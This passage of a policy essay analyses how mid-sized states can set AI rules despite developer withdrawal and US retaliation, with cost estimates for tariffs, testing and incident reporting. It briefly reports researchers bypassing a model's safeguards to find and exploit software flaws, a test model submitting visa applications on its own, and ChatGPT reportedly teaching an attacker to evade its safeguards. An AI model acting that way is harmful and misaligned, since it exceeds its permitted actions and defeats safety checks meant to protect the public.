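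A firm that withholds a product is more likely to be bargaining if it is also asking for the rule to change. Apple (2025) asked the Commission to repeal the DMA nine months before it announced the Siri AI delay. Apple also gains if European iPhone owners blame Brussels for the delay. In *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, an opinion article critical of the law, Markeviciute (2026) says the delay turned the DMA from a Brussels debate into a consumer issue.

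Apple offered Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers and Vision Pro headset, which the DMA's access rule does not cover. Privacy law and weak demand are therefore unlikely to explain why Apple withheld it on phones. A security problem on phones or a bargaining tactic could still explain the decision, and the terms of an eventual launch would help distinguish between them. If Apple launches with equal access for rivals, the delay was probably at least partly about compliance. If it launches only after the Commission grants extra time, withholding the product will have worked as a bargaining tactic.

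The earlier delay to Apple Intelligence also shows why officials should ask what local users would have had without the delay. Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought the service to EU iPhones. A Parisian who wanted to use it in French therefore lost almost nothing, because it had not been available in French anywhere else.

### Testing the productivity claim

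Firms and their allies often warn that a country without the newest AI will fall behind economically. The studies of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT suspension conflict, and they provide little evidence of a large short-term effect. But the suspension lasted only four weeks, and the models available then could do much less than today's.

Danish evidence covers more kinds of work. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, and the researchers found no measurable effect on pay or hours. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the savings are probably larger now.

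Suppose a country produces $2 trillion a year, half its workers use AI, and each of them gets 3% more done. AI then adds about $30 billion a year. If a developer with a third of the users leaves, $10 billion of that is at risk, but if four-fifths of those users switch to an equally good rival, the lasting loss is $2 billion a year. If every developer leaves and nobody finds a substitute, the country loses all $30 billion. If AI helped workers get 10% more done instead of 3%, the loss would be about $7 billion when one developer leaves and $100 billion when they all do.

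The claim is therefore weak when one chatbot is missing and strong when a rule drives out the whole industry. Delaying a feature such as Siri AI does little harm, because an iPhone owner in Madrid can still use another company's chatbot.

### Products that companies depend on

All the European cases in the table are delays, so nobody had yet built anything on the products. Withdrawing a product that customers already use does more harm.

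A student who loses one chatbot can open another the same afternoon, but a bank that uses a model in 200 internal processes has to check that each still works with a replacement. If each check takes one person ten working days, a team of 20 needs 100 working days, or nearly five months. The bank may also need new contracts and its regulator's approval. During that time, it has to do the work by hand, run untested systems or suspend the processes.

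In cyber defence, a slightly worse substitute may not be good enough. Suppose the best model can find 90 serious flaws in a hospital's software, and the second-best can find only 70 of them. If the hospital loses access to the best model and an attacker still has it, the attacker can find 20 flaws that the hospital cannot. In office work, the same gap between the models might mean only a few more corrections.

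If a firm withdrew a model that a hospital uses, the hospital's patients would suffer most, though they may never have heard of the model. An official who counts only subscribers will leave these patients out of the estimate of harm.

### A checklist for officials

An official can check five things before setting a condition that a developer might refuse. The table applies these checks to Australia's plan for mandatory standards, assuming that Anthropic responds by withdrawing Claude.

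| What to check | Australia without Claude |
| --- | --- |
| Substitutes | ChatGPT and Gemini could do most of the work, but the same standards would cover their developers |
| Affected groups | Software firms and large employers would lose more than casual users; hospitals and utilities may depend on Claude through their suppliers |
| Notice period | A large bank might need about five months |
| Public support | A poll should ask whether people still support the standards if Claude leaves |
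| Prepared fallback | A second supplier for critical services, and a downloadable model tested on Australian computers |

The harm to Australia if Anthropic withholds Claude depends mostly on whether OpenAI and Google accept the draft standards. If they do, losing Claude is an inconvenience for most Australians, but if they also refuse, the country loses Claude's closest substitutes at the same time. The government should therefore ask all three developers about the standards before it treats any of them as a replacement for another.

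Australia also limited its fallback options when it banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, so ministries may need a downloadable model from another developer, such as France's Mistral. They would have to test it on real tasks, since a model that summarises letters well may be useless for finding flaws in hospital software.

Apple told Europeans about the Siri AI delay 14 weeks before releasing its new software on 14 September. The bank would need more notice than that. A law could require longer notice, but a developer that was leaving anyway might ignore it. The government has more control over its own purchases. It could insist on six months' notice in its contracts with Amazon and other cloud companies, which have businesses in Australia to protect, and encourage banks and hospitals to do the same.

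Public support is the hardest thing to prepare. Canada's experience suggests that ministers should tell the public what it could lose before the firm does, and plan for the event that will make the loss look worst, as a wildfire did in Canada. In Australia, that event might be a cyberattack on a hospital that had just lost its best defensive tool, so the standards should not take effect until hospitals that rely on the tool have a tested replacement.

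## Preparing for retaliation by the United States

A government that has prepared for a developer's departure may still have to deal with the developer's home government. Most of the firms in these disputes are American, and since 2025 the Trump administration has treated foreign taxes and rules on them as a trade matter. By early December 2026 it had threatened many more tariffs over technology rules than it had imposed. But in June of that year, for an unrelated reason, it cut off every foreign customer from two of the newest AI models in a single evening.

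### How a company's complaint reaches Washington

Meta cannot sue Australia for breaking the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States. Only the two governments can bring a case under it, so Meta has to persuade the US government to take up the complaint.

On 4 June 2026, Meta (2026) publicly argued that Australia's planned news charge "plainly violates" the country's trade agreement with the United States, which promises American companies "treatment no less favourable" than Australian ones receive. It also compared the charge to digital services taxes that had already led the United States to open trade actions. Constantin (2026), in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, points out that this argument had two audiences, the Australian treasury and the US Trade Representative (USTR), who runs American trade policy.

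Trade associations made the request more directly. CCIA asked for trade remedies. NFTC (2026), another American business group, set out more of the legal case, arguing that the charge discriminates against American suppliers and digital products. It also argued that the charge may break a ban on performance requirements, which are rules that make a foreign firm do something for the local economy in return for better treatment. This second argument has some merit, because a platform can reduce its charge by paying Australian publishers.

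The White House already opposed the charge, having called it "foreign extortion" in April, according to Capital Brief's *Labor dismisses Meta's news incentive gripe as more Trump tariffs loom*. After the law passed in August, the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform asked USTR to investigate it. Gao (2026), in *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*, reports that some Republicans wanted to retaliate against "loser country" Australia.

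When the US government takes over a company's complaint, its retaliation can hurt people with no part in the original dispute. Meta can withhold only its own services from Australians, but Washington can put a tariff on Australian beef. The company also loses control of the dispute, since its government may settle for less than the company wants. This happened to Apple when American pressure eased after Britain limited its encryption order to British users.

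### The tariffs available after the Supreme Court's ruling

Until February 2026, the US president's fastest way to impose tariffs was an emergency-powers law from 1977. Trump had used it to declare an emergency and, within days, set tariffs on almost any country at whatever rate he chose. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. Hours later, Trump ordered a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days (Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026)).

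The ruling left several other tariff powers in place.

| Power | Highest rate | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | No fixed limit | USTR must investigate first |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | 15% | Lasts 150 days unless Congress extends it, and should normally treat all countries alike |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | No fixed limit | Covers particular products, such as steel or cars, after a national security investigation |
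| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | 50% | The country must be discriminating against American commerce; presidents have left it unused for decades |

Section 301 is best suited to disputes over technology rules. A company can petition for an investigation, or USTR can start one itself. USTR asks the foreign government for talks and collects public comments. It then decides whether the practice breaks a trade agreement, or whether it is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. By law, USTR generally has a year to decide.

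If USTR relied on Meta's claim that Australia broke the trade agreement, it would first have to use the agreement's dispute procedure, and any tariff would have to match the value of the harm. Neither requirement applies to a finding of discrimination, so USTR would probably prefer to make one.

A Section 301 case can also move much faster than the law requires. In March 2026 USTR began investigating 60 economies over their failure to ban imports made with forced labour. *US slaps 12.5% tariff on Australia* (Kelly, 2026) reports that USTR held two rounds of hearings and received more than 2,100 comments. The tariffs took effect on 24 July, just as the temporary 10% tariff expired. The rates were 10% and 12.5%. Australia got the higher rate, which its deputy prime minister said "makes no sense" (*New U.S. tariff "makes no sense", says Australia's deputy PM*, Xinhua, 2026).

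USTR's stated reason for this tariff was forced labour, and the tariff also applied to 59 other economies, most of which had no news charge. It was therefore not retaliation for the news charge Australia was preparing at the time.

The same caution applies to the tariffs that USTR proposed on 25 November against 14 economies, including Japan and South Korea. They concern "structural excess capacity", meaning subsidised factories that produce more than the market needs. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tariffs need a public hearing and may not take effect until January. Britain, Canada and Australia are not on the list, although Australia would be a much more likely target than Japan if the tariffs were a punishment for technology rules.

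### Trade deals and visas

Washington can also ask for changes to technology rules as part of a wider trade deal. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules, even though the tariffs had a different legal purpose. A tariff imposed over forced labour or excess capacity could become leverage in the same way, so an official should distinguish the reason for a tariff from what Washington might want in return for removing it.

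Visa restrictions put pressure on individuals. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreign officials who, in its view, censored Americans. That December it barred Thierry Breton, who had overseen the EU's law on online content as an EU commissioner, and four other Europeans, who worked for campaign groups. A visa ban does not hurt a country's exporters, but it may make regulators hesitate to sign an order, especially if they have family or career plans in America. The policy targets speech rules and would be a poor fit for a rule on securing AI models, although the law gives the secretary of state wide discretion over visas.

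### The threat of a 100% tariff

On 26 June 2026 Trump wrote that any country imposing a digital services tax on American companies would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, and he singled out European countries. The tariff would override existing trade deals. About half of European OECD members had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax, according to a count by the Tax Foundation, a research group, cited in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The European Commission promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" if he went ahead, according to Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty over digital services taxes* (2026).

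None of the four powers in the table clearly allows a tariff of that kind. Sections 122 and 338 cap the rate well below 100%, and Section 232 covers only particular products. Section 301 has no cap, but USTR would need at least a few months to investigate. The Supreme Court's ruling therefore made the threat of an immediate tariff much less believable than it would have been a year earlier.

Trump could still order the tariff and leave importers to challenge it. The courts took about a year to strike down the first of his emergency tariffs, and exporters lost sales in the meantime.

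Eight weeks after the threat, Australia passed its news charge, which Meta, NFTC and Gao all compare to a digital services tax. No 100% tariff followed. On 8 September Australia announced a draft law that would let users switch off the algorithms that choose what they see on social media, with fines of up to A$109.2 million for companies that broke it. The White House responded with another warning and grouped the fines with digital services taxes (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). Australia replied that it saw no risk to the relationship (Jose, 2026, *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism*).

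### What happened to four governments

Canada gave way fastest. Its digital services tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada gained little else from the concession. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, giving other reasons, and in October Trump broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. By 2026 the US government was objecting to Canada's Online News Act, and Meta was hoping the trade talks would settle that dispute too.

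Britain has kept the 2% tax it introduced in 2020 on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. In 2021 USTR found the tax discriminatory and announced a 25% tariff on $887 million of British goods. It immediately suspended the tariff to allow time for talks on a global tax agreement, and dropped it later that year. In February 2025 Trump told USTR to consider reopening the case. Britain's trade deal with the United States that May did not change the tax.

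In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI. Britain's decision to keep its digital services tax may have contributed, since press reports listed the tax among several American complaints, along with food standards. But no US tariff over the tax appears to have taken effect by December 2026, more than six years after Britain introduced it.

South Korea's ruling party had been working on bills to restrain dominant online platforms and protect the businesses that sell through them. In July 2025, 43 members of the US House of Representatives asked the administration to oppose the bills in trade talks, and the party slowed its work on the bills. In November, the two countries published a joint statement in which Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way, including through platform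 regulation. In return, the United States agreed to a 15% tariff on most Korean goods, although Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States probably did more to secure that rate.

Korea's promise has been flexible in practice. It did not stop the KMCC from fining Google and Apple in October 2026 under an existing law. It also did not protect Korea from tariffs for other reasons. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the 15% rate to 25% because Korea's parliament had been slow to approve the investment, and in November Korea was on the excess-capacity list.

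Australia passed its charge despite the warnings. The assistant treasurer, Mulino, said the charge "would stack up" against a Section 301 investigation (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*). As far as public reports show, USTR had not opened one by early December. Australia should still prepare for retaliation, because the first returns under the charge are not due until the end of the month, and Washington may act once American companies have to pay.

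The two governments that kept their measures have so far faced no tariffs over them, while the two that made concessions still face new demands. Canada may still have been right to give way, because Trump had actually broken off trade talks with it and it had far more trade to lose than Britain or Australia.

### Comparing revenue with exports at risk

*Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news* (Maguire, 2026) reports that the Australian charge is expected to raise up to $215 million a year, treated here as US dollars. Australia sold the United States about $17 billion of goods in 2024, so about $79 of exports are at risk for each dollar the charge raises.

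A tariff would not stop all of those exports, and Australia would not lose the full value of the ones it did stop, because exporters could sell some goods elsewhere and some workers could find other jobs. Suppose the lasting loss to the country is one-fifth of the lost sales. The table compares three forms of retaliation, with a guess at how far sales would fall under each.

| Retaliation | Goods affected | Fall in sales | Lasting loss per year |
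| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% tariff, sized to match the charge | $0.86 billion | 40% | $69 million |
| Extra 10% tariff on everything | $17 billion | 15% | $510 million |
| 100% tariff on everything | $17 billion | 80% | $2.7 billion |

The tariff in the first row resembles what USTR planned for Britain in 2021. Even if Australia were certain to face it, the charge would bring in about three times what the tariff would cost. The expected cost of an extra 10% tariff on all Australian goods would exceed the revenue from the charge if the chance of that tariff were above 42% ($215 million divided by $510 million). For the 100% tariff, the threshold is 8%.

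An official therefore has to judge how likely the extreme tariff is. One reason to think it unlikely is that American importers would pay it first and pass much of it on to their customers. In November 2025, when beef was expensive, Trump exempted it from his tariffs. Beef is one of Australia's largest exports to the United States.

The same method explains much of Canada's decision. Its tax was likely to raise about $1.05 billion a year, but Canada sold the United States about $412 billion of goods in 2024, roughly $390 for each dollar of tax. If the chance of a 100% tariff was above 1.6%, the expected loss was greater than the tax revenue. Britain's tax raises a similar sum but puts only about $68 billion of exports at risk, so its threshold is close to 10%. In June 2025, the US president could also still set tariffs by declaring an emergency.

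The sums leave out who gains and who loses. Australian publishers receive the money from the charge, while farmers and manufacturers would pay for the retaliation. A minister might find that hard to defend in a farming district even if the country gained overall. The government would benefit from identifying the most exposed industries before passing the law and deciding whether to compensate them. A Section 301 investigation would usually give it several months to arrange any compensation.

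A safety rule for AI developers may bring in no money, so the official has to put a value on the reduced risk. USTR would struggle to justify a large tariff in response to a rule that cost developers little, at least if it sized the tariff to the harm, as it did in 2021. American companies would have a much bigger loss to report if a rule delayed a model's release worldwide.

### Do the rules discriminate?

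The United States argues that these measures single out American companies without mentioning nationality. In August 2025 Trump wrote that digital taxes and regulations were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". Meta made the same argument about the Australian charge in June, describing it as a tax on three foreign companies.

Governments reply that they regulate companies by size. A Commission spokesperson told the Associated Press that such taxes apply to "all large companies, regardless of their origin". Australia makes the same argument, citing TikTok. Gao adds that international tax rules date from about a century ago and mostly let a country tax profits from activities carried out there. A company can now earn a lot from Australians while doing most of its work elsewhere, so Australia has a reason to want a new tax regardless of who owns the company.

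The size argument is valid but limited. If the largest firms in an industry are American, any rule for the largest firms will mostly affect Americans. But a government can also choose a size threshold because of which companies it would catch. The Australian charge is also harder to defend than an ordinary tax paid into the general budget, because the money goes to Australian news companies, some of which compete with Google and Meta for advertising.

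Even a good argument that a measure applies to companies by size may do little to prevent retaliation, because under Section 301 the United States Trade Representative (USTR) decides whether American companies have suffered discrimination. Britain made this argument about its digital services tax, and USTR still ruled against it. The argument is more useful for persuading other governments, American importers and perhaps an American court.

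An AI law would face the same complaint, because a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations currently covers mostly American developers. If it also covered the largest Chinese ones, the government could cite them in its defence, as Australia cites TikTok. The government should also avoid exempting a local developer that crosses the threshold.

### When Washington withholds the models

The June export-control order shows a different kind of American power, since it was not a response to any foreign rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave a small group of cyber defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

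On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that other public models could find the same flaws and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

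The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, a category that is unlikely to include a bank in London. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

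Both depend on treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export of it. The Harvard article doubts this, because the user gets answers but never receives the model itself, and because the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign rivals can still copy much of a model's ability through distillation. One company sued on 23 June, but the order ended a week later, so the legal question probably remains open.

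The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these partners as major American firms and government agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost 19 days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 for cyber defence.

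The United States also obtained commitments from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promises to give US officials expanded early access to test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, report serious safeguard failures to them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, so the order was not solely responsible. Still, these measures closely resemble what Australia hopes to obtain through legislation, and the United States obtained them in under three weeks without passing a law.

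Politicians in Britain, Canada and elsewhere called the order a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

The United States might use the same power to punish a country for its AI rules. This would be faster than a tariff because it needs no hearing. An order against one country would also be easier to obey than one based on nationality, since Anthropic could block users by location. But the order would reduce the sales of the American company the government was trying to protect and send customers to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Its shaky legal basis would also look worse if the stated purpose were to change a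 foreign law. An outright ban therefore seems less likely than quieter pressure, such as giving the country's hospitals and banks access to a new model some months after everyone else.

The risk of an American order covering several developers still makes a second American supplier a weaker fallback for a bank. During the June dispute, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). For its most important systems, the bank would need the other fallback on the Australian checklist, a downloadable model.

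## Setting conditions on how frontier models are developed

A government that has estimated the value of its market and prepared for retaliation still has to decide what to ask for. A country like Britain can probably get developers to provide incident reports and access to their models for testing. It can't slow down training worldwide by threatening to close its own market, and even a large group of countries might fail.

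### One model for every market

When Japan made Apple change its fees, the gains went to app developers selling in Japan. A frontier AI developer sells the same model everywhere, so if Britain got one to protect its model better against theft, people in Brazil and Kenya would be safer too.

This gives Britain a weak reason to insist. Britain has about 3% of the world economy, so if the benefits of a safer model spread in proportion, it would get 3% of them while taking all the risk of losing the product or facing American tariffs. Every other mid-sized state has the same reason to wait for someone else to act. The developer also has more reason to refuse, because it must weigh a worldwide cost against its sales in one country.

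A rule that applies when a model goes on sale may also come too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the US State Department in October 2026 that one of its test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. A rule about models on sale in Britain would not have covered a test model. The government can close this gap by allowing a developer to sell in Britain only if it reports serious incidents involving any of its models.

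### Ranking the possible conditions

The table ranks six conditions by their likely cost to a developer with sales of $80 billion a year. Most of the costs are guesses. The cost of a delay is based on the assumptions that a new model adds 20% to sales, or $1.33 billion a month, and that half of the added sales is margin.

| Condition | Likely cost to the developer | How outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
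| Publish a safety framework | A few million dollars a year | Easy to read, but hard to tell whether the developer follows it |
| Report incidents | A few million dollars a year, plus embarrassment | Hard, because often only the developer knows |
| Give a national institute access before release | Tens of millions a year | Easy, because the institute runs the tests |
| Meet security standards | Hundreds of millions a year | Inspectors need to enter the laboratory |
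| Delay a release worldwide by a month | About $670 million per release | Easy, because release dates are public |
| Limit training | Billions | Very hard, because the computers are mostly in the United States |

Testing access looks like the best condition to set, because it costs the developer little and is easy to check. A published framework costs even less, but California already requires one, so a British requirement would change little. Delay is also easy to check, but a single month's delay would cost the developer almost as much as it earns in Britain in a year.

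Governments could also ask developers about automated research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such a report would take little effort to write, but developers would worry about revealing their methods to rivals, and a regulator would find it about as hard to check as an incident report.

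### A British rule on incident reports and testing

Suppose Parliament passes a law with two conditions for selling frontier models in Britain. A developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours and give the AI Security Institute 30 days with each new model before selling it there. By the earlier estimate based on GDP, Britain accounts for $1.6 billion of the developer's annual sales, so at a 50% margin the developer would lose $800 million a year by leaving.

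Staff and computing for the reports and tests cost the developer $60 million a year. It releases four new models a year, and each reaches Britain a month late. At the 20% gain assumed above, the delays cost it $107 million in British sales, or $53 million in margin. Complying therefore costs $113 million a year, about a seventh of the cost of leaving. If ten other countries copied the rule and each added $30 million to the annual cost, the total would be $413 million, and the developer would still stay.

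South Korea's market is about half as large. The same rule would cost a developer $87 million a year there, compared with $400 million for leaving. With ten imitators, the cost of complying would rise to $387 million, so even a small miscalculation by Korea could make leaving the less expensive option.

The developer would probably release each model elsewhere and start British sales a month later, because holding the model back worldwide for the British tests would cost $2.7 billion a year, more than three times what the British market is worth to the developer. British testers would then be testing a model that Americans were already using. The tests would still be useful, because a developer that learns of a flaw in its safeguards will usually find that the simplest fix is one for everyone. But during that month a hacker abroad could use the model against a British hospital.

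Britain could avoid the delay by testing alongside the Americans. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an executive order signed in June asks developers for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. If both governments tested in the same month, the British rule would add no delay and would cost the developer only $60 million a year.

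The testing requirement is easy to verify because the institute runs the tests itself and can repeat some of them on the released product, in case the developer submitted a more cautious version. Compliance with the reporting requirement depends mostly on the developer's honesty, but officials could compare its reports with those it sends to Washington and Brussels, and the law could protect employees who reveal an incident that the company hid. A fine of 10% of British sales, or $160 million, would make hiding an incident expensive without giving the developer a reason to leave.

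For most British customers, waiting a month for a new model would be a minor nuisance. The delay would matter more in cyber defence, so the law could let hospitals and utilities use a new model for that purpose during the tests. If the developer left altogether, these organisations might have to rely on a downloadable, open-weight model, which would protect them less well but still give them some defence. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

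The US government would struggle to object to the incident reports, because it has required them itself since October. According to Aydogan, the White House called reporting a national security obligation but specified no penalties in its statement. The task force in charge also told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

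Testing is more likely to cause a dispute. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order authorises no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of models. A British ban on selling untested models would look much like pre-clearance. Britain could soften the rule by allowing sales after 30 days regardless of the test results, unless ministers separately decided to block the sales.

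A developer would therefore probably accept the rule. Britain would learn more about new models and get some flaws fixed, but if a test went badly, Britain could block the model only in its own market.

### A demand to stop training

Suppose Britain tells the developer to stop training more capable models for six months or lose access to the British market. If rivals caught up in the meantime and the developer lost a quarter of its yearly margin, the pause would cost it $10 billion. That is more than twelve times what it would lose by leaving Britain, and over three times the $2.9 billion it would lose by leaving all five mid-sized states. Adding the EU, with an economy of about $21 trillion, would raise the potential loss to about $7.2 billion. The estimates are rough enough that this larger group might succeed, but Britain alone clearly would not.

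Britain's leverage is weak on the other tests too. The developer has no separate British training run to stop, and British officials could not see what was happening in its American data centres. The US government would have a strong reason to retaliate. Britain would most likely lose the product while the training continued.

An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends demanding a pause as a stopgap if the United States is on course for total dominance. It accepts that the US may refuse, because it would give up a great deal by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI is low. The essay also relies on stronger threats than closing a market, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

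### How Britain got testing access without a law

Since Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, leading developers have let it test models before release, although no law requires them to. These tests found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Developers presumably cooperated because they got skilled testers for free and wanted to learn about flaws before release.

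In September 2026 the arrangement temporarily broke down. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, reportedly without the institute having tested them (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A US official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

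The US government then reversed its decision, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

A legal right to test would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House. They would probably have obeyed the White House anyway, because most of their revenue and staff are in the United States. Britain would then have had to suspend sales of the new models or ignore its own law. The hypothetical rule should therefore let the regulator grant an extension when another government causes the delay. A legal right would be more useful against a developer that had lost interest in being tested.

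British ministers are not seeking such a right for now. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it writes a British AI law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes disagreement within the government over how far rules should go, which may partly explain this position.

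### Canada and OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada had no AI law to enforce when it learned that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police. According to the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and members of its safety team had recommended alerting the Canadian authorities.

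Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February 2026. Before the end of the month, the company told them it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police and would now report an account like the attacker's. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact. Canada obtained these promises without threatening a sales ban, but they required little of OpenAI, and Canadian officials had no legal power to check whether it kept them.

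OpenAI was much less willing to hand over information. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Families had already sued in California, according to *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (AFP, 2026). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that when the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, the company asked a court to review the order.

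According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026), an American journalist obtained part of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and found that it had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia then asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

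Public anger is an unreliable way to change how developers train models. It helped here because a specific, terrible event made OpenAI's policy look indefensible, and because the company could revise that policy without changing the model. A poorly secured laboratory may cause no scandal until someone steals its model. A law that let officials demand documents would help before that happens, and if Canada had passed one earlier, the province might have avoided some of its court battles.

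### Bargaining for access or for safety

Some analysts think mid-sized states should use their leverage mainly to secure a supply of AI. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that ordinary subscriptions and business contracts are too unreliable for something so important, and that governments should negotiate national framework agreements with developers. He worries about three dangers, each with its own remedy:

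- A supplier may raise prices or offer a worse model, so customers need to be able to switch.
- It may cut supply when chips are scarce, so a country should get its computing from several places.
- It may cut the country off completely, so the most sensitive work needs secure domestic data centres, with an allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback.

Agreements to guarantee supply would use up bargaining power that a government could otherwise apply to safety. It could, however, pursue both aims by promising a developer several years of public contracts in return for guaranteed supply and early access for testers. Unlike a law, such a deal would reward the developer for cooperating, but it would not bind a developer that declined to sign.

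The Forethought essay proposes a more confrontational approach. It argues that allies of the United States should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces, and should build leverage before American power grows much further. They could host data centres, buy shares in developers and support American foreign policy. If that failed, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

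Japan and South Korea could make that threat more credibly than Canada or Australia because they supply more of what chipmakers need. But the threat would endanger military alliances that matter far more to them than access to AI chatbots, and the essay acknowledges that the idea is well outside current political debate. Following the essay's advice to adopt AI widely would also make a country more dependent on the developers it wants to influence.

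Chatham House and Brookings are more cautious, favouring partnerships and a wider choice of suppliers. Adding a second supplier would not change how the first trains its models, but the government would lose less if the first withdrew, so it could risk asking for more later.

Critics of regulation expect even modest demands to drive products away. Leicht writes that the size of the European economy long persuaded technology companies to accept costly rules, but that this "has lately started failing". Apple's delay of Siri AI in the EU fits his account, and Britain's business secretary has given a similar warning about AI laws. The criticism is strong when one country alone imposes an expensive duty, but much weaker for incident reports, which developers already have to write for the US government.

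Developers do not oppose every rule. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI wanted stricter rules than the executive order contained. It adds that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. A government should therefore set its threshold high enough to exempt small developers, who could not afford $60 million a year in testing costs.

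### Joint action

Several countries could adopt the same rule and enforce it together, but their existing agreements commit them to much less. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched an initiative to ensure international control over AI. More than 20 countries joined it, including Canada and Germany, according to NTB's *Burnham*, a Norwegian wire report.

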